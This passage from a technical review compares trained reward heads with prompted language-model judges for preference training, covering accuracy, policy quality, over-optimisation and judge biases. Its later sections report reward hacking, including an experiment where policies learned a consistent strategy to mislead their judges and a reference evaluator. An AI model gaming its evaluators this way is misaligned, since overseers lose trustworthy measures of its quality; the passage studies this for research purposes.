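labels. This is probably too low. Stiennon's measurements stop at 8,000 comparisons, and accuracy usually falls faster when data are very scarce. A few thousand labels seems a more reasonable guess for a small head against a strong judge of that period. Against a current judge, the number could be much higher, or there might be no crossover at all.

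*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes fitting a probe to 500 labelled pairs and using its predictions to label more data for DPO. Training directly on original labels gave a better policy once there were somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them. This comparison addresses only a related question, because it didn't include a prompted judge.

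A small set of preference labels may be more useful for training a judge than for training a reward head. Huang and colleagues started with 10,000 preference pairs and kept 707 that were difficult, varied and reliably labelled. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama 3 8B's score on RewardBench from 68.8% to 76.5% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 77.4% to 80.0%. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had written for each example also helped.

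### What accuracy means when people disagree

Suppose that on every pair a share *p* of people prefer the same answer, and that a scorer picks this majority answer on a share *q* of pairs. If each test label comes from one random person, the scorer's measured accuracy is

$$a = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q$$

With *p* = 0.8, a scorer that sides with the majority on 90% of pairs scores 74%, and one that does so on 80% scores 68%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. If *p* were 0.75 on the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4o's 67.7% would mean that it picked the majority answer on about 85% of pairs. Low scores on public votes may therefore reflect disagreement among voters as much as errors by the scorers. Scorers can still be compared on the same test set, but not across test sets, because *p* varies.

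Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that their judge does well on summaries, where it agreed with human preferences 78% of the time and people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. But a scorer that usually sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than a careful person, especially since the test left out the pairs people were unsure about.

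Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Ziegler and colleagues note that even labellers who understand the task in the same way disagree a lot about similar answers. Many of the pairs a reward model handles in training are similar, because the answers all come from one policy. A test set that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's is easier, and a high score on it may not predict high accuracy on similar answers.

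A judge with modest accuracy can still be useful for ranking whole models. GPT-4o disagreed with about a third of the votes on Chatbot Arena, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Each model appears in about 1,600 of the pairs, so many errors cancel out. Reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, so it can't rely on the same averaging. Separate tests are needed to show whether higher accuracy leads to a better policy.

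A scorer can pick the right answer for the wrong reason, and even a random guess between two answers is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' critiques with the human critiques in HelpSteer3. When the judges chose correctly, their critiques failed to match the human ones 26% of the time for Gemini itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a trained judge with 7 billion parameters. Some of these critiques may give valid reasons that the human annotators didn't mention. A reward head writes no critique, so this test can't measure how often its correct choices rest on something irrelevant.

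## Which approach trains the better policy?

In the most direct human evaluation so far, which used models from 2023, a policy trained on a prompted judge's preferences did as well as one trained on human preferences at writing summaries and helpful replies, and it produced fewer harmful replies. In later experiments, both prompted judges and well-known reward heads failed to improve models that were already well tuned. Several of these experiments also show that a scorer's accuracy only roughly predicts how good the resulting policy will be.

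### What people preferred

Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 policies against two reward heads of the same size, one fitted to human labels and the other to labels from the largest PaLM 2. They also tried the smallest PaLM 2 as a judge, both to label data for a head and to score answers directly. For each prompt, three evaluators read answers from several policies and ranked the answers without ties.

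The table shows how often people preferred the first policy's answer. The starting model had been fine-tuned to write summaries or follow instructions, but not trained with reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels vs starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Large judge's labels vs starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
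| Large judge's labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Small judge's labels vs starting model | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Small judge's direct scores vs starting model | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Small judge's direct scores vs small judge's labels | 60% | 56% | – | – |

The policy trained on human labels and the one trained on the large judge's labels were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging 161 and 164 characters against 132, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. A logistic regression on the ratio of the two summaries' lengths estimated which one people would prefer if the lengths were equal. This correction removed more than half of each policy's lead over the starting model, but the two policies stayed close to each other.

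For harmlessness, evaluators rated each reply separately as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe. The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on the judge's labels. Correcting for length raised the last two figures to 78% and 91%. The judge's advantage is clearest here, but the measure doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%.

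Direct RLAIF had the highest win rates over the starting model, even though its judge was the smallest PaLM 2. On helpfulness, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. But Lee and colleagues didn't directly compare direct RLAIF's answers with those of the policy trained on human labels, and the indirect comparison is too imprecise to rank them. In a separate experiment, training on human labels gave a win rate of 74% over the starting model on summaries, or 67% after correcting for length. The corrected figure for direct RLAIF, 65%, falls between that 67% and the 61% in the table.

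The team compared direct RLAIF with a head trained on the same small judge's labels, and people preferred the direct version 60% of the time. They suggest it did better because nothing was lost in training a second model and the judge couldn't become outdated as the policy changed. Another possible reason is that the small judge strongly favored one position when it compared summaries, a bias that can't affect a rating of a single summary.

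A prompted model also helped choose the policies in these comparisons. For each training run, the team picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples before choosing one. An AI judge may therefore have contributed to the quality of the policy trained on human labels.

### A less accurate reward and an equally good policy

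The reward head trained on the large judge's labels agreed with held-out human preferences less often than the head trained on human labels, by about 5 percentage points on summaries and 8 on helpfulness. Yet people liked the policies trained with the two heads equally well.

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation for this. They trained two summary policies that differed only in the prompt used to label the data. The detailed prompt with reasoning gave more accurate labels than the basic prompt but a less accurate reward head. People preferred the detailed prompt's policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Choosing the more accurate head would therefore have selected the worse policy. The more accurate labels did lead to the better policy, but two policies are too few to establish a rule.

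This may be partly because the accuracy test rewarded the human-label head for learning its labellers' particular habits. The evaluators who later ranked the policies were probably different people, so those habits would have mattered less to them. Training a head on both human and AI labels didn't help either, as people preferred the resulting policy to the human-label policy only 48% of the time.

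### Prompted and trained judges in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared prompted judges with fine-tuned ones over the course of training on a short-story writing task. It didn't test reward heads, but its results show what fitting a judge to preference data adds when the judge trains a policy.

The study's standard, its reference evaluator, is itself a learned model. The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 21,000 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit. The two stories in each pair responded to the same prompt, and the team treated the one with more votes as better. The fine-tuned model matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

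Some judges learned to answer directly by imitating the reference evaluator's verdicts. Reinforcement learning trained the others to reason first, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. Each judge then trained a policy with online DPO. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the software discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. The team saved new stories from the policy every ten steps, and the reference evaluator later compared them with stories from other stages and runs.

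The results are Elo ratings, which put Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with a fine-tuned direct judge reached a peak score of 961, while the same policy trained with an off-the-shelf direct judge reached 476. At that gap, the reference evaluator would pick the story from the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge about 94% of the time.

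Fine-tuning helped the reasoning judge less reliably. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge peaked at 803 around step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460, although its rating from that judge kept rising. The off-the-shelf reasoning judge's policy finished ahead, reaching its highest rating of 542 at step 460. But a 41-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons, and ten steps earlier the fine-tuned judge's policy had led by 577 to 414. This late reversal is weak evidence that the off-the-shelf judge was better. The fall from 803 is more informative because it shows that a team needs to know when to stop training.

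The fine-tuned reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the direct judges at every size. But policies trained with the direct judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings, and their peaks averaged 126 points higher across all eight. They then fell an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with the reasoning judges. Even the same reasoning judge trained a better policy when saved after 250 steps than after 300, although its accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

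Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the direct judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. (These ratings come from a larger set of comparisons, so they aren't comparable with the 961 above.) Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version slightly beat the 14-billion one, 1,507 to 1,451. Larger policies peaked sooner under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

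The choice of reference evaluator probably favours some of the judges. Only the fine-tuned judges were trained on its labels, so they were almost guaranteed some advantage over the off-the-shelf judges. The reference evaluator also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, which may help the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of fine-tuned judge, it chose the direct judges' stories in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

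Highly rated policies could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. Readers would probably tire of that quickly, but the reference evaluator compares two stories at a time and can't detect repetition across the whole set. No human raters read these stories, and each setting had only one training run, so the study is stronger evidence that accuracy can be misleading than that direct verdicts are generally better.

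### Errors on the policy's own answers

An accuracy test counts every error equally, but training doesn't. Raychev and colleagues show this with the DPO loss. For a pair of stories, let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the better story minus that for the worse one, less the same difference under the starting model. If the judge labels the pair correctly, the loss is −log σ(βΔ). If it gets the pair the wrong way round, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives

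$$\nabla L_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla L_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The harm from an error therefore depends on ∇Δ, which shows how changing the weights would shift the policy between those two stories. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. One makes scattered mistakes, so the unwanted changes point in many directions and partly cancel out. The other always errs in favour of stories with a dramatic first line, so its mistakes all push the policy in the same direction.

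The pairs used to test the judges also differed from those used in training. The study measured the judges' accuracy on human-written stories by different authors, but in training they compared two stories by the same policy, which kept changing. A judge can be accurate on the first kind of pair and poor on the second. Discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts also meant that each judge trained the policy on a different selection of pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer these effects as possible explanations because they couldn't measure how much each contributed.

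### Rewards that barely separate the answers

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which is the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to the same prompt. For two answers *y* and *y*′ sampled independently from the policy, it equals

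$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four summaries of the beach post. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125. A second model scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. It ranks the middle pair wrong, so its accuracy is 83%, but its variance is 0.085, 680 times as high.

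The gap matters because the policy's gradient weights each answer by how far its reward lies from the average:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

If every likely answer scores close to the average, each term is close to zero and the weights hardly move. Razin and colleagues prove that training can't quickly correct this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance at the start. If every prompt resembled the beach example, this lower bound would be nearly nine times as high for the perfectly accurate model as for the other one.

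The paper's second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly compared with a model that ranks almost every pair wrong. With *n* possible answers, the inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as 2/*n*, the share of pairs that contain any one particular answer. For example, it could score a single excellent answer far above the rest and rank all the others backwards, and the policy would still learn to write the excellent answer.

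This second proof assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each possible answer, which real language models don't have. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The team's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters still support the main point. In some of them, training on an imperfect reward model gave a better policy than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model separated the answers more.

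Developers usually rescale rewards before using them, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information. After rescaling, the score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter only relative to the overall spread of scores. A reward head can do badly if its scores differ greatly from prompt to prompt, because dividing by the wide overall spread shrinks those gaps. GRPO avoids this by rescaling within each prompt.

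A simpler reason a prompted judge can have low variance is that its most likely ratings often tie. If all the answers to a prompt get the same rating, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is another reason to use the weighted average of the judge's ratings.

Low variance can't explain the results for creative writing, because online DPO uses only which story won. It is unknown whether low variance explains the earlier puzzle about the two PaLM 2 heads. The theory implies that no reward model is best for every policy, because a reward model that separates a weak policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger policy writes.

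### Heads built on a different model

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict performance in two uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they generated 16 answers per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not trained on preferences, and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

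Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward heads to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows five of these runs. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, mostly in maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions, so they can't be compared with each other. Before training, the policy scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

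| Model beneath the head | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The head built on Llama had the highest benchmark score and picked the best answers from the 16 samples, but it barely improved the policy when used as a training reward. Two other heads built on Llama did only slightly better, reaching 55.8 and 56.4. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to affect the result.

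Among heads built on Tulu models and trained on Tulu's preference data, with or without Skywork's, accuracy made little difference to the policy once it was reasonable. Nine such heads had benchmark accuracies from 49.8 to 68.7, and the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Accuracy did matter below 49.8, where the head trained on flipped labels made the policy much worse.

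Malik and colleagues don't establish why a head from another lineage fails, but their tests show that reward models slightly favour text from the model they are built on. A head built on Llama may pull a Tulu policy towards a style it can't easily adopt. Best-of-N sampling wouldn't reveal this, because it only chooses among answers the policy already writes, whereas PPO keeps pushing the policy towards new ones.

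The finding matters to anyone who downloads a reward head from the top of a leaderboard. The team recommends applying that head's training recipe to one's own model instead. The finding might also apply to prompted judges, which usually come from a different family than the policy, but this experiment didn't include any. Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF result on helpfulness fits the pattern, since the judge and starting policy were the same model, but they didn't test a judge from another family.

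### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran the largest test with human votes, training a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of nine public reward models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the answer the reward model scored highest as the preferred answer and a random answer from the same 16 as the rejected one. After training on these pairs with DPO, they put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, and visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

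| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork, 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork, 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four policies were clearly better than the starting model, one was perhaps slightly better, and four showed no improvement. The policy trained with the largest reward model came last. The best policy gained only 38 points, so voters would prefer it to the starting model about 55% of the time. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been through preference training, so it had less room to improve than the starting models Lee and colleagues used.

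Here accuracy did predict the outcome fairly well when the test used human votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between accuracy and the policies' Arena scores, and about 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's worst categories. A single weak area may matter so much because the policy can exploit it during training. Among these strong reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with success. Prompted judges are very good at ranking whole language models, but that ability barely predicted success.

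The training setup may have made accuracy matter more here. All the answers came from the starting model, so the reward models never scored text from a policy that had changed during training. DPO also used only the order of the scores, which removes any effect of reward variance. The Arena supplied both the votes for the accuracy test and the votes on the final policies, so a reward model that had learned Arena visitors' tastes would do well on both. The correlation is also uncertain because it rests on only nine reward models.

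The team didn't train a policy with a prompted judge. GPT-4o might have produced about as good a policy as Athene-RM-70B, since it was slightly more accurate on the human votes, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

### Checklists and rubrics

A prompted judge may be a better training reward if it answers more specific questions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the judge a checklist suited to each instruction. For the beach post, the judge might check whether the summary mentions the first date, includes the request for tips and stays under the length limit. They describe the method as a very large mixture of prompted evaluators.

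The experiments compare the checklists with two trained reward heads and with the same judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, working without a checklist. In one baseline without a checklist, the judge uses a nearly identical prompt and gives 25 sampled scores from 0 to 100, so only the checklist differs. In another, it rates every answer on the same four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness.

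Chen and colleagues later compared similar methods with newer trained judges, including their own RightDiff. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on each method's preferences, and language models graded the resulting policies. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. The last column gives AlpacaEval scores corrected for answer length.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
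|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Prompted judge | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Prompted judge with checklists | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| ArmoRM (reward head) | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork (reward head) | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM (trained judge) | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RightDiff 8B (trained judge) | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

Checklists turned a reward that made the policy worse on AlpacaEval into one that improved it on every measure. But they didn't consistently beat reward heads on these benchmarks. The Skywork head did better than checklists in all three columns, and ArmoRM did better on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena-Hard. Skywork's strong result is surprising because two Skywork heads brought no improvement with human voters in the Arena test. The disagreement may come from the different starting models, but it is also a reason to be careful with benchmarks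 that language models grade.

A judge fine-tuned to write its own rubric for each pair of answers produced the best results in the table. Chen and colleagues developed that judge themselves, and it leads the Skywork head by only 1 to 2 points in two of the three columns. The result agrees with experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on ranking-based rewards, in which fine-tuned judges also trained better policies than a reward head of the same size, again as rated by a language model.

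The plain prompted judge did much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where it matched human feedback. The most likely reason is that their policies had only been fine-tuned on examples, so even rough preferences could improve them, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned most of what a judge asked only to pick "the better answer" could teach it.

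## How does each go wrong when a policy is optimised against it?

A reward model approximates the standard its developers care about, and a policy trained against it for long enough finds answers that score well for other reasons. A reward head is most likely to fail when an answer exploits a shortcut it learned from its preference pairs, or when an answer is unlike those in the pairs. A prompted judge has biases and blind spots from its earlier training, and the prompt removes only some of them.

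### A score that rises while quality falls

Over-optimisation means training a policy so hard against a reward model that the model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the policy's answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward heads in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a reference evaluator. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. When they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the reference score peaked and then fell.

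Simple formulas fit the reference score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for N up to 60,000.

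For reinforcement learning, the reference score peaks at *d*\* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where it equals β*d*\*. Because β appears in the exponent, the peak is very sensitive to it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 1/3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55, with a score of 2.5. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to a divergence of 106 and a score of 3.1.

In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A larger reward model therefore let the policy train further and reach a higher peak. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes through the same data were no better than one. Policy size made little difference to where the peak came, at least for the two sizes tested.

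Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one by treating the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* draws is about σ√(2 log *n*) above average, and *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* answers. If *K* is the KL divergence and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the policy's average gain is at most

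$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Optimising harder raises *K*, but once *K* passes the second term, only more labels can raise the limit. That term is a logarithm, so ten times as many labels make it worth increasing *K* by only about 2.3.

To test the effect of label count, the team trained heads of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reference evaluator. The highest achievable reference score grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 labels to 300,000 adds about 90% as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000. These tests used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of existing samples, not reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 is not a usable setting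 for a training run.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods and found that the formula used for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also described how GPT-4 rated their results.

### Drift penalties and fresh labels

The usual defence is a KL penalty, but there is little evidence that it does more than stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same KL divergence got the same reference score whether or not they were trained with a penalty, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues later tried four penalty strengths with a fine-tuned judge that didn't reason, and reward hacking appeared at every strength.

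Stopping training early works if the team knows when to stop. They can't judge this from the reward model's score, because it is still rising at that point. They need another measure, usually people's comparisons of answers from several stages of training.

Fresh labels attack the cause more directly. Suppose a team covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model on new answers before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final reference score would be

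$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With the invented values above, four stages would raise the score at the old peak from 2.5 to 5.9. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up to the total distance. The team didn't test it, and expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

In canonical RLAIF, the new labels come from the same judge as the old ones. The new labels keep the head accurate on the policy's latest answers, but they repeat any mistake the judge makes consistently. New labels from humans likewise repeat any consistent bias the labellers have.

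### Shortcuts and unfamiliar answers

Random noise in a head's scores can't explain why the reference score falls. If the head's score is the true quality *X* plus independent, normally distributed noise *Z*, both averaging zero, then an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the score varies as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, but quality still rises. Quality can fall only if the errors change in some way as the policy changes.

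Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that the policy produces answers unlike any in the training data, and they use length as an example. The longer of two short summaries of the beach post usually includes more of the facts, so labellers often prefer it. A head can fit those labels by rewarding length itself. This fails once the policy starts adding words that carry no information, because the training data has no pairs that would train the head to score them lower. The team had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

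Duan and colleagues list phrasing and style as other common shortcuts, and note that a fix for one known bias, most often length, tends not to help with others. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models in that study relied more heavily on length. Duan and colleagues' remedy makes the head build its score from a few non-negative factors, which is meant to limit shortcuts. They report that it substantially reduces over-optimisation.

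Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer. Scores from models trained from different random starts tend to differ most on unfamiliar answers, so a team can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. According to Aouad and colleagues, such methods can reduce over-optimisation. But if all the models learned to favour longer answers from the same labels, they will all score a padded answer highly and the ensemble won't flag it. Training and running several large models also takes more compute, though heads that share one frozen language model would add very little.

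### A judge's biases

Prompted judges also give long answers higher scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) credits this finding to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which also reported that judges are sensitive to the order in which answers appear and favour their own text. In the summarisation experiments by Lee and colleagues, length accounted for part of direct RLAIF's lead over the starting model, so training on a judge's scores can lengthen a policy's answers even without a reward head trained on human labels.

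Recent evidence for self-preference is stronger, although the results conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had several models rank medical answers and found that each model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked those same answers. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and the bias was no weaker without a rubric.

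One explanation for self-preference is that a model finds its own text easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers that a judge found similarly predictable. Among the most predictable answers, the bias was still clear on programming problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias) but almost absent on medical questions (1.03). The bias was stronger when the judge could identify the answer as its own.

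Two other studies found little or no bias toward a judge's own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges chose their own family's text 3.8% and 2.6% more often than other judges did, while a Qwen judge chose its own family's text 2.8% less often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human ratings and the average of the other judges, and found no family effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task and the models, so a team can't assume that another study's estimate applies to its own setup.

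Self-preference can directly distort a comparison between two companies' models. In GRPO training, a bonus that the judge adds equally to all of the policy's answers cancels out, but self-preference still matters when some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others do. Training then favours those answers, and the policy drifts towards the judge's style. Reward heads have a milder version of this problem because they slightly prefer text from the model they are built on.

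Mistakes that the policy and the judge share are probably more harmful than a shared style. Suppose both tend to read "first ever date" as "first date with this girl". The policy will write summaries with that error, the judge will give them full marks, and more training will not correct it. Two models from one family are more likely to have learned the same misreading. A judge from another family should catch more of these errors, but it may also train a worse policy, as heads from a different model lineage did in Malik and colleagues' experiments. A panel of judges helps only where its members make different mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* argues that agreement among language models is not evidence of agreement with people.

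A policy can also exploit omissions in the judge's prompt. A judge asked only "Does this summary convey the post faithfully?" has no instruction to penalise a summary that repeats nearly the whole post. In one test by Liu and colleagues, giving an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each instruction raised its agreement with a reference evaluator from 42 to 61, on a scale where 100 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the same rubrics added only 2 points. A prompted judge therefore depends much more than a fine-tuned one on what the prompt mentions, and a policy under training will find what the prompt leaves out. Such omissions are easy to fix once someone notices them.

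### The Meta and Yale experiment

The most detailed study of what happens when a policy trains against a judge came from Meta and Yale in March 2026. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference evaluator that scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of those scores to make judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. They then used each judge's scores as the reward to train policies from three small instruction-tuned models, and used the reference evaluator to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

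The table shows how well some of the fine-tuned judges agreed with the reference evaluator before any policy trained against them, and how that evaluator rated the policies at the end of training.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
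| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference evaluator first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference evaluator first | 89.3 | High |

The judges that didn't reason led to the kind of reward hacking Gao and colleagues had described. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their reference scores fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell at every judge size. A judge's agreement score didn't predict the outcome, since the policies trained with the highest-agreement judge in the table failed while those trained with the lowest-agreement judge scored well.

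The team didn't test reward heads, but these results probably apply to them too, since a judge that answers immediately works in much the same way.

Policies trained with the best reasoning judges seemed to do far better. Their reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. But when the researchers read over 100 answers from one of these policies, they found it consistently used the same strategy to mislead the judge into giving scores the answers didn't deserve. The strategy also worked on the reference evaluator, even though its instructions already warned about manipulative answers, and it kept working after the team rewrote those instructions to target that strategy.

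The same policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, then did well with GPT-4.1, a judge not used in its training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to mislead judges, and scored 86.2% on the section of hard technical prompts, nearly level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

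This probably happened because a judge trained to copy the reference evaluator's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit the other. The other judges had different weaknesses, so the reference evaluator could still detect that policies trained against them were getting worse. In any experiment that uses a language model as its true standard, including Raychev and colleagues' work on stories, a falling reference score is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising one doesn't rule it out. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could.

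The team ran only one test in which they trained policies against a judge that had not been fine-tuned, the case closest to an ordinary prompted judge. The judge, Qwen3 4B, reasoned before giving each score. It soon gave the policies much higher scores, but their scores from the reference evaluator showed only limited improvement.

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on manipulative answers, updating the judges' prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several judges. They didn't try these in the study. Reading a sample of the policy's answers is a safeguard that takes less work, and is how the team found the problem.

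### Whose standard the policy learns
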